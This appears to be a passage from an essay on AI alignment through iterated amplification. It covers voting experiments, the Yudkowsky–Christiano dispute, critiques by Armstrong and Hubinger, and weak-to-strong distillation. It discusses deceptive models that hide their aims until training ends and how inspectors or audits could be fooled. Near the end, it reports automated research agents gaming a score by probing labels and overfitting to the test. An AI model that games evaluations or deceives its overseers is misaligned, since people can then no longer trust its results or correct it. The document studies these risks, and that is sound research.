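*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that avoids most of these difficulties. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. When earlier tests asked leading models to write out a whole solution, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

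Meyerson and colleagues had the model make one move per call. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that always works. The strategy is to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model had to reply with its move and the resulting position, both of which went into the prompt for the next call.

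For each move, the software collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case for a vote), the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At an error rate of one in a thousand per move, about a thousand of the moves would be wrong without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. Each additional vote cuts the error rate per move about a thousandfold, so the required lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of moves.

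The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering and made on the order of one error per thousand ordinary responses. With a required lead of three votes, it completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. This took more than three million calls, nearly all of them for the first three votes on each move.

Voting was affordable because the steps were small. If each call had to produce many moves, two correct copies would still agree completely, but far fewer calls would be entirely correct. By the researchers' formula, at a 1% error rate, calls of 500 moves would cost more than a hundred times as much as calls of one move.

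In two trial runs on the same 10,000 random positions, GPT-4.1-mini got no position wrong both times. This is only limited evidence that the errors were independent. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten errors, and even if a fifth of them were common to all runs, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no overlap.

The full run gave a better measurement and showed that votes sometimes failed on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. The number was much higher when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Excessive length and bad formatting were both signs that the model had become confused, and the error rate rose to about 10% once an answer ran past roughly 700 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues had guessed this in advance,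 so in the main run they discarded such answers and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors.

One move still needed 18 votes. The model had to move disk 2, which was at the top of a peg with disk 14 at the bottom. In some of its answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk, because 14 came first in the list, and moved disk 13 onto it. These wrong answers put disk 13 in two different places in the list, which split their votes. The correct answer won, and its lead kept growing as the researchers drew more samples. They found no apparent reason why a few positions were so much harder than the rest.

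If the wrong answer had been more probable than the right one at even one of those positions, a larger k would have made failure there more likely, and the run would have failed. The method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step, which a low average error rate doesn't guarantee.

The experiment tests voting but not distillation, because nobody trained a model on the results. The researchers also provided the strategy and the division into steps. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, they let copies of the model propose ways to split the problem and vote on those proposals as well. This is closer to what an amplified overseer does, although multiplication still has one right answer. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

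### Voting when many answers are acceptable

Copies of a model can vote on whether an answer is acceptable even if they would each write a different one. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had one copy of a model write a response and several others vote to approve or reject it. If too few approved, the first copy wrote a new response and the others voted again. This removes the difficulty in Christiano's example of 99 good answers, provided the voting copies can tell good answers from bad ones.

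In one of two tests, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, then a user insisted on a wrong answer, and the model ended up with a wrong answer 62% of the time. When four of six checkers had to approve the response, that fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked response. In the other test, an older model gave away a password in 22% of its replies to an attack, and the same rule cut this to 3.2%. Each test used a single prompt, so the results show that the method can work but not how well it would work in general.

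The method needs at least one safe response to have a higher chance of approval than any unsafe one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible responses is enormous. They also found that mistakes shared by the checkers raise the cost of reducing failures. If every bad answer to the maths problem were equally easy to catch, each tenfold cut in failures would add 3.8 times the cost of one unchecked response. Some bad answers fooled the checkers more often than others, and allowing for this raised the estimate to 9.9 times.

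### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried task decomposition on a task with no single right answer. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for the model to read at once. They did not use voting, but their results suggest what problems voting would have to deal with.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued upwards until one summary was left, usually after three more levels. People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of its summaries, and the researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. This saved a great deal of human time, because a person needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and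 another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks took.

The researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and about 15% scored 5. KDnuggets' *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021), based on OpenAI's announcement, describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and they often read like a list of events.

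Ratings for whole books were also clearly lower than ratings for any of the separate tasks that went into them. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulated from one level to the next. For example, in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

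Raters at the next level up could not detect that mistake, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was other summaries, so a faithful summary of a false one would score well. Summarising discards most details, and most small errors with them, but a good summariser would keep an event as important as a marriage proposal.

Wu and colleagues would have liked the raters to use the lower-level summaries as an aid and go back to the book when something looked confusing. They began with a simpler version because their models could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and because their preferred version would have complicated both the software and the raters' work.

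Errors from lower in the tree also affected the training signal, because raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason that training on the whole tree did no better than training on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them. The last model they trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, and they couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck as the cause.

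Three copies would almost never write the same summary, so a vote could not rely on matching answers. The copies would have to approve or reject one another's work instead. They might well catch a slip, such as a name that one copy had confused. Voting is less likely to help with the marriage proposal, because every copy would read the same passage without the rest of the chapter. Giving the checkers more of the book would help more than adding checkers.

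### How often models make the same mistakes

Recent measurements suggest that models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on another set of about 14,000. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

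Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs, so better models may not make voting work better. Kim and colleagues also graded other models using one model's answers as the key. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the key contained the same mistake.

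Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors and a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. The comparison with people is rough, because some of the correlation may come from surprises that no forecaster could have predicted, and the human range comes from earlier research.

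None of these studies measured copies of a single model, which is what Christiano's scheme would normally use. Only random sampling and differences in the prompt can make such copies disagree, so their errors probably overlap at least as much as those of models from rival companies.

But we can't put 60% directly into the earlier arithmetic. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the arithmetic uses how often the other copies are wrong when one of them is. That rate depends on the task. On the Towers of Hanoi, GPT-4.1-mini could follow the procedure but occasionally made a mistake, and another attempt nearly always corrected it. On a question about law or economics, the model may have learned something false, in which case asking again won't help.

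Voting is also less useful in amplification than it seems. Imitation training already tends to remove scattered mistakes if the model gives its most probable answer, and a vote among copies is largely another way of finding that answer. Voting still helps when the model reasons at length before answering, since many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer and no one can directly read off which answer is most probable.

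The mistakes that survive a vote will do the most damage in the next round. In the earlier example, copies fail 1% of the time and have a fifth of their failures in common. After a three-way vote, common failures make up more than nine tenths of the remaining failures. An overseer that uses those answers will make the resulting mistakes consistently, so X will learn them, and every copy of X will then make them too. If X learns them all and adds none of its own, the ten calls in the next round fail about 18% of the time, even with another vote. That is much lower than 63%, but far above the 0.03% that independent failures would give.

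Several methods might make the copies' failures more independent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each copy or adding some noise to the prompt. This could help when a particular wording causes the error, but it wouldn't correct a false belief. Using different models could correct one to the extent that the models learned different things, but it brings back Christiano's problem of unequal abilities.

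*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates both limits. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and failed independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the real models had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

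## The Yudkowsky–Christiano dispute over inexact imitation

In 2018, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued over whether imperfect copying only makes a system less skilled or can also make it misaligned, meaning that it stops trying to do what its operators want. For example, a copy that is slightly worse than its overseer at comparing air fares will give slightly worse advice, but one that has picked up a different aim could skilfully give advice that serves that aim instead of the traveller. The kind of mistake matters because voting cannot remove mistakes that every copy makes.

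In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky set out his objections and printed Christiano's replies between them. He warned that his objections might rest on a misunderstanding of the proposal. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely accepted Yudkowsky's description of them, but he didn't see why Yudkowsky apparently thought overcoming them would be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

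### What an exact copy would guarantee

Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to produce a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can run the program, check that it solves the cube and count its moves, so the reward is easy to define. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile-phone signals, and this wouldn't affect the reward.

Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Engineers want a program optimised for X, a solved cube, and nothing else. They can test for X, but they have no simple test for the absence of every hidden side effect Y. A visitor to the hotel in the earlier example could at least check for sea views, whereas here nobody knows what to look for. A careful team has to solve this new problem before going ahead, while a careless team can just train on X. Yudkowsky guessed that difficulties of this general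 type would add about two years to a project.

An exact imitation of a person avoids the problem, because if a programmer would never hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver, neither would an exact imitation of that programmer. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach, and said he would be fairly comfortable handing enormous power to an exact imitation of Christiano.

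Yudkowsky did not think anyone could safely build an exact imitation of a person, because copying someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. It is harder to build a Go program whose moves a scholar can't tell from a particular old master's than to build one that beats him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI system that could copy an intelligent person perfectly would therefore probably be smarter than any person. Engineers would have to trust it to copy honestly, so they would need an aligned superintelligence before they could start.

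### Three ways to be slightly wrong

A less powerful system could make a less exact copy. Yudkowsky asked how quickly the guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse, and his answer depends on what "worse" means.

If inexact imitation means a small distance between the outputs, Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear very quickly when the imitator is clever and works against its operators. Ten lines of code that send a phone signal, hidden in a program of 5,000 lines, leave 99.8% of the program unchanged. The imitation loss −log p has the same weakness. A model that answers as the overseer would, except for a harmful answer one time in a million, has an average loss only about 0.000001 higher than a perfect copy's.

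If the copy behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, the guarantee is fairly good, because a slightly less intelligent Christiano wouldn't hide transmitters either. However, engineers would have to know for certain that this was the only difference.

If the copy were instead one that no human could tell from the original, Yudkowsky thought the guarantee would be lost, because it would cover only the side effects that a human can detect.

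So a copy could be safe despite making frequent, obvious mistakes, or dangerous despite passing every test. Error rates, like those from the 2018 puzzles, don't distinguish these cases because they measure only how often a copy makes mistakes, not the consequences.

More testing doesn't easily solve this. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested training a million varied predictors, finding the questions on which they disagree, and asking a real person those questions to eliminate the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky imagined an amplified system that sends 10^15 messages, of which a dishonest predictor needs to corrupt a billion. The predictor can do this by shifting only a millionth of the probability from true messages to false ones. Each comparison with a real person then lowers its odds relative to an honest predictor by only a millionth.

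After a million comparisons, those odds have fallen only to about 37% of their starting value. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million, and Yudkowsky put the figure at 14 million if a million predictors can each gamble on different answers. Each comparison uses a day of someone's thinking, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of work. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor. But he had already become pessimistic about using large groups of predictors. He agreed that a scheme a million times slower than its competitors was hopeless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

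### The conditions Yudkowsky set

Yudkowsky turned his objections into a list of things he would have to believe before taking the method seriously as a practical plan. He writes D for the amount of imperfection that the method allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much imperfection. Several D-imitations can work together as an amplified system, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of that whole system. He would have to believe that:

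1. AI systems able to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations will exist before some other AI ends the world;
2. both kinds of copy reliably preserve the goodness of the people copied;
3. the combined system is intelligent enough to change the world's prospects decisively, the goodness of its members controls what the whole does, and copying the system preserves this;
4. engineers can trust the copying, either because they trust one powerful AI to do it or because they can get faithful copies out of many AIs that they don't trust.

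Yudkowsky asked why engineers who could trust one powerful AI to copy faithfully wouldn't use the same technique to align a powerful AI directly. He argued that a method based on untrusted AIs would have to work with perhaps a hundred carefully vetted people and run at most about 20 times slower than an ordinary system.

Yudkowsky doubts that the members' goodness would control what the whole system does, even if every copy is perfect. He compares the amplified system to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese replies. That person can't use the replies to order the food they like. Similarly, thousands of good people who each handle a fragment of a problem might carry out a plan that none of them understands and all of them would reject.

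Yudkowsky proposed the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a mathematical technique for training neural networks, as a test. In his example, each worker starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and is replaced the next morning. He didn't see how any number of such workers could invent the technique unless they were mechanically running a program that did understand it.

Christiano agreed that aligned workers can run a harmful process without knowing it, and his argument did not assume that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific pressures, such as a search for whatever wins approval, and he wanted to combine weak agents in ways that add ability without adding such pressures. Whether that is possible depends on how finely people can divide intellectual work. In the comments, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working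 for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. A sceptical reader thought they plausibly could, since a week leaves time to learn what the others have found, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week.

### Christiano's reply on inexact copies

Christiano also thought perfect imitation was implausible, and his approach did not rely on it. He expected the copies to make many mistakes, and wanted a system in which those mistakes would reduce competence without producing harmful optimisation. A model could then be much less capable than its overseer and still be aligned.

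He proposed two protections. The overseer has to be able to tell when an action has a harmful side effect, which he calls informed oversight. A smarter system judges the model's work and gets some information about how the model produced it. For instance, engineers could train a second model, which shares the first one's parameters, to explain the first one's decisions. With the Rubik's Cube program, the overseer would see the finished code and an explanation of what each part was for.

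The other protection is against failures too rare to appear in ordinary training. Christiano favoured searching for inputs that provoke them, verifying models mathematically, and using tools that make a model's internal workings visible.

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, argues that the overseer should be capable enough to check the model it trains, because amplification adds more capability than distillation loses. The newly trained model is therefore stronger than the previous model but weaker than the team of previous models that inspects it. Examining everything would be impractical, so the team audits a random sample of actions and penalises the model severely for any sign of subversion.

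Some arithmetic shows what the audits have to achieve. Suppose the model gains g from subversion that goes unnoticed and loses L if the overseer catches it. The overseer audits a share a of actions, and an audit detects subversion with probability d. Subversion doesn't pay if

a·d·L > (1 − a·d)·g.

If audits cover 1% of actions and never miss, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. If those audits catch only one case in ten, it has to be more than 999 times the gain. If the overseer can't detect some kind of subversion, no penalty is large enough. A severe penalty can therefore make up for rare audits, but Christiano's plan still needs informed oversight to keep d above zero. Training also penalises only what the model does during training, so he needs separate techniques for the worst cases.

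Another part of the reply is that the model has less to learn than Yudkowsky feared. Christiano wanted to make it corrigible rather than teach it everything people value. Roughly, a corrigible model tries to help its operators, keeps them in control and accepts correction. A model with a slightly wrong idea of human values might resist being fixed, but a slightly imperfect corrigible model should welcome correction. In Zhu's account, Christiano's intuition is that somewhat corrigible agents want to become more corrigible.

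Yudkowsky cited evolution as a warning in an interview that a reader quoted in the comments. Natural selection optimised humans to pass on their genes, yet people have hundreds of other goals and no explicit goal of maximising their descendants. Christiano replied that nothing in evolution worked to prevent this, while engineers could test situations in which the intended goal and its substitutes diverge. He thought the task was closer to breeding an animal for docility than to breeding one that cares about a precise, complicated goal.

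This reply weakens the objection that only an exact copy could be safe, but it makes safety depend on checking the model, a problem Christiano did not claim to have solved. He called informed oversight and worst-case training hard problems, and said that if either informed oversight or reliability proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". Zhu lists producing understandable descriptions of arbitrary reasoning as a major open problem, and admits that nothing guarantees a model's explanations match its actual reasoning. How to combine aligned agents without introducing misaligned behaviour was also an open problem.

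Earlier that spring, Christiano had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he suggested that it might fail because corrigibility was incoherent, too hard to learn or lost in amplification, or because amplification magnified some errors that nobody could easily control. Wei Dai won $5,000 for arguments about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a point close to Yudkowsky's Chinese Room. Langlois argued that even if each helper sees too little text to be manipulated, the helpers together may act as a general-purpose computer, and a hostile question could contain a program that they run without recognising it.

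### Errors that no copy recognises

The audits and votes in Christiano's plan work on errors that some aligned agent can spot. Suppose a travel helper has learned to leave out risks that the traveller didn't ask about. The omission looks like brevity, and every copy does it. When thousands of copies serve as helpers in the next round, they leave out risks from answers about passports, medical care and political unrest. The new model learns each omission as the overseer's considered judgment, so one small, uniform error becomes many different ones.

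Imitation can easily produce such errors because the training data leaves out some of what the person knew. H might advise against an airline because of a bad flight years ago. The model is trained only on the question and the advice, so it may infer that the ticket was too expensive. It could learn corrigibility in the same way, learning what a cautious helper does in familiar situations but not why, and then act differently when the situation changes.

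Christiano would answer that a corrigible model looks for its own mistakes, so small departures should shrink. We can illustrate this with a simple calculation. Without correction, if each round of copying moves the model a distance s in a random direction, it will typically be about 10s from where it began after 100 rounds. If each round also removes 10% of the accumulated distance, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3s. Even weak correction can keep the distance from growing indefinitely, provided it points back towards the original standard.

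The overseer might not stop small errors from accumulating over many rounds of training. In round 50, it consists mostly of copies of the model from round 49, and it corrects the new model towards its own idea of corrigibility, which has also drifted. A vote among those copies would keep each model close to its predecessor but would not stop the whole series from slowly drifting. The human H remains in the system and could keep the standard fixed, but H can judge only work that a person can understand. I find this the hardest objection to dismiss because it requires neither a hostile model nor a dramatic failure in any single round.

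### Armstrong's criticisms

Stuart Armstrong had no real objection to the copying step and thought its success was a question for experiment. His doubts in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) concern alignment, which the copying is supposed to preserve. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can only sort messages, but the same filter might do harm if it could also send them. Alignment is therefore always relative to a set of tasks T(n) and a set of available actions P(n). Armstrong accepted that engineers could probably ensure that the next model stays aligned on the old tasks with the old actions. But amplification is meant to give it harder tasks T(n+1) and a wider set of actions P(n+1), and good behaviour in the earlier rounds doesn't establish how it will behave with those.

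He also pictured H in the later rounds as a king with all-seeing ministers. H can't understand the problem without the model's summaries and forecasts, and the choice of which true statements H sees can lead H to almost any decision. A bias shared by the ministers is enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire. Human preferences are also vague and sometimes contradictory, so perhaps any summary would shape what H ends up wanting.

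Armstrong's most concrete example shows how imitation can turn into optimisation. H asks many copies for a plan, takes the first one that looks good and stops the rest. The next model learns to produce plans like those H accepted. If, for illustration, 1% of the plans are manipulative, and H accepts half of those but only a tenth of the honest ones, manipulative plans make up 4.8% of the accepted plans. If each new model copies the accepted plans faithfully and H keeps accepting plans at the same rates, the share rises to 20%, 56% and 86% over the next three rounds.

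In this example, the overseer's method of choosing had the same effect as reinforcement learning, even though no one gave the model a reward and the copying contained no errors. Pure imitation thus protects against overseer exploitation only if the overseer doesn't select among the model's outputs, or selects well.

Wei Dai replied in a comment on Armstrong's post that corrigible models, which try to keep the user in control, can tolerate more errors than models that pursue learned values. He added that this advantage might be an illusion. Armstrong was doubtful because he had repeatedly failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work. The reply also doesn't remove the selection effect, which favours persuasive plans even if no copy intends to manipulate anyone. Armstrong would have written a very different critique of a more modest proposal, in which people amplify themselves moderately,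 keep the amplification safe by other means, and use the extra ability to work on alignment.

### Hubinger's inspections during training

Two years later, Hubinger divided the problem into two questions. Outer alignment is whether we would like a model that really pursued the training objective, and inner alignment is whether training will produce a model that pursues it. For imitative amplification, the objective is to match HCH, the idealised tree of humans. Hubinger saw some promise in that target because all the optimisation in it should come from people whose behaviour the engineers can control, but training might still not produce a model that pursues it.

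As with goal misgeneralisation, a model could match the overseer's answers throughout training while having a different aim, perhaps because it benefits from looking well-behaved until training ends. Yudkowsky's doubt about a copy that no human can tell from the original also applies here, to the process that produces the model's answers.

Hubinger's remedy is to inspect the model repeatedly during training. In his notation, the model M imitates Amp(M), the overseer written earlier as Amplify(H, X). Whenever the engineers update Amp(M), a human assisted by an earlier version of M checks the current version for deception, using tools that reveal its internal workings and inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. If the check finds a problem, the engineers fix it or look for a different approach before training continues.

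The schedule matters because a deceptive model may begin to hide its deception, so the inspectors need to catch it early. The inspectors are always at least as strong as the systems M was trained to imitate. But M could become stronger than those systems if it learns to do their work more efficiently, which Hubinger notes it must do for the method to be practical. Even an inspector stronger than M could miss a hidden motive if motives are easier to hide than to find, which depends on how good the inspection tools are.

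Checking for a property that rules out deception might be easier than checking for deception itself. Hubinger suggests myopia, which means that a model chooses each answer by how close it comes to a fixed standard, such as HCH, rather than by the answer's consequences. In amplification, M's answers influence the human's answers, which M then has to predict. A non-myopic M might therefore make its answers simpler and less useful so that the human is easier to predict. This would create a gap between M and the idealised overseer even if M had no hostile aim.

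Engineers could also train M directly on the inspectors' estimate of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, which Hubinger analyses as a separate proposal. This training pushes M towards passing the inspection, which is useful if M can pass only by being safe. If M can also pass by confusing the inspectors, training will reward that too, and the inspectors become another overseer to exploit. Inspectors who reject every model they don't fully understand would be harder to fool, but perhaps no capable model would pass.

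### The case that imitation is probably safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, 2025), Cohen and Hutter doubt that imitation produces such hidden aims. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. Since an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, they conclude that anyone who predicts this outcome needs a careful argument for it.

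Cohen and Hutter reply to six such arguments, most of which describe a goal-seeking process that arises inside the imitator and takes over its outputs. In one, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and a process that makes those decisions might seize the world's resources to predict better. They answer that this process would never have seen its choices affect anything outside the computation before the prediction was finished. It could explain everything it had seen with a simpler model of the world in which its choices have no such effects, so it would have no reason to try to influence anything outside the computation.

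Another argument concerns the deceptive model that Hubinger worries about, which imitates people during training and pursues its own aim afterwards. Such a network needs one part that predicts what a person would do and another that decides whether to do it. During training, the second part always decides to imitate the person. A component that produced the same output without making a decision would be simpler and work just as well, so training should erode the deciding part or repurpose it. Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and some designs complicate it.

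Their argument from history is incomplete even for ordinary people. No one has ever had the power to control everyone else, so nobody knows what most people would do if they suddenly got it. The claim that few people would choose extinction seems safer, and it is all Cohen and Hutter need, since they address only extinction. A model could avoid causing extinction and still mislead travellers or give bad advice on economic policy.

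### Copying amplified systems instead of people

In the first round of iterated amplification, the model copies a human who works nearly alone, and the argument from history applies fairly well. After ten rounds, the model copies a system that does the work of thousands of cooperating agents. There is no record of how such systems behave, so the argument from history can't settle whether they are safe. A faithful copy would be only as safe as the system itself, and Yudkowsky and Armstrong dispute the safety of that system.

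Cohen and Hutter also rely on the difference between human planning, which is good but a little lazy, and perfect planning, which would use every available resource. They argue that an imitator of people would learn the human kind. As the overseer becomes more capable, its planning may become less lazy, which would weaken this reply.

Their arguments about the inside of the network apply better to amplification, because they don't depend on whom the model copies. Training still favours accurate prediction, and a part that always outputs yes is still redundant. However, amplification complicates the claim that an internal process has no evidence of its effects on the world. The model's answers influence what H writes, which then becomes training data. A process that optimises only the current prediction could ignore this loop, but the training data would contain traces of it.

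A bigger limitation is that Christiano's plan combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Zhu says imitation mostly gets each new model started, while most of the alignment guarantee comes from reinforcement learning with the overseer's help. Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they regard as a serious extinction risk. Their case therefore supports the imitative version Hubinger analyses more than the version Christiano defended.

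One way to try to preserve the safety of imitation is to train on reward while penalising the model for moving away from the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as standard practice for leading language models. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the imitator gives an action probability p, a model that always takes that action has a divergence of log(1/p), which is about 6.9 when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million.

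A good imitator should be unsure in unfamiliar situations. If it has never seen what a trusted person does there, it may give a noticeable probability to things that person would never do. The penalty for doing those things is then small, and a large enough reward outweighs it. Cohen and colleagues show that the constraint becomes unreliable when the imitator is Bayesian, meaning it spreads its belief over the explanations that fit its data. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which gives formal limits on how far the model can stray but so far takes too much computation to use.

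### What experiments could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and experimenters could test them on models whose correct behaviour they know.

| Disagreement | Observation that would favour Christiano | Observation that would favour Yudkowsky or the other critics |
|---|---|---|
| Do inexact copies lose skill or alignment? | As copies get worse, they make more ordinary mistakes, but a determined search finds no more harmful behaviour | Copies with nearly perfect average accuracy behave harmfully on inputs that such a search can find |
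| Can an amplified overseer see what a model is doing? | Inspectors find side effects that another team has hidden, even as the model approaches their own ability | Detection falls sharply as the model gets stronger, or after it trains against the inspectors |
| Do subtle errors shrink over many rounds? | A small fault planted in an early model fades without anyone pointing it out | The fault spreads to new kinds of question while each model still agrees with its predecessor |
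| Can many brief contributions replace long study? | Teams of short-term workers solve problems that normally take one person months of learning | Teams stall when the problem needs a concept that no member has time to learn |

Christiano expected good demonstrations of this kind of teamwork within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, he said no, and that progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. The delay counts against his forecast more than against the method, since slow progress doesn't show that the work can't be divided.

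Inspectors who catch every fault in a model that people can check by hand might still miss one in a model that is better at hiding it, so how detection changes as models become more capable matters more than any single success. Armstrong's objection about new tasks and powers is partly conceptual, because people have to say which tasks and powers alignment should cover before they can test whether it survives a round.

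The question about skill and alignment is the easiest to start testing, because a test requires only a teacher with a known trait and a student that learns from the teacher's outputs. Researchers can then check whether the student has acquired the trait, even when the outputs don't appear to mention it.

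## What a student model copies from its teacher

Researchers test what a student learns through distillation by training it on a teacher whose mistakes and habits they already know. Students often avoid many of a weak teacher's mistakes. But they can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that contain no mention of them, so checking the teacher's answers for errors doesn't reveal everything a student will learn.

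### Students that outperform a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied a stand-in for scalable oversight in which a small model supervises a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained the large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers and called its score the strong ceiling.

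Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the possible improvement over the teacher that the student achieves:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher).

If a teacher is right on 60% of test questions and the student would be right on 90% after training on correct answers (the strong ceiling), the gap between them is 30 points. A student that is right on 75% after learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of those points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

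The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when their teacher was close to them in size, but they recovered almost none with the smallest teachers. Students did worst at predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, where they usually recovered about a tenth of the gap. This is discouraging for oversight because reward models do this job when companies train on human feedback.

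Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models in which each labelled questions for a larger one, much like rounds of iterated amplification without the helpers. Several small steps worked better than one large step in chess, helped only a little on language questions, and did not help in predicting preferences.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later repeated the basic experiment with smaller open models. Students outperformed their teachers on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The group tried several ways to increase the effect, but none helped consistently.

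### Anthropic's automated researchers

By 2026, AI agents were looking for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times larger. The student had to predict which chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent could propose ideas, run experiments, share its findings with the others and submit predictions to a server that returned a performance gap recovered (PGR) score.

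Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

That score may overstate how well the method works, because the agents could submit as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, let them tune their methods to the test questions. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, twice the human baseline for code. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

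The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked.
- Some agents trained many versions with different random seeds, kept whichever scored best and used it to train the next generation.
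- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted and checked whether the PGR had gone up, which revealed the correct label for that question.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Nobody on the team had predicted the tricks, and when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

### When a student corrects mistakes and when it learns them

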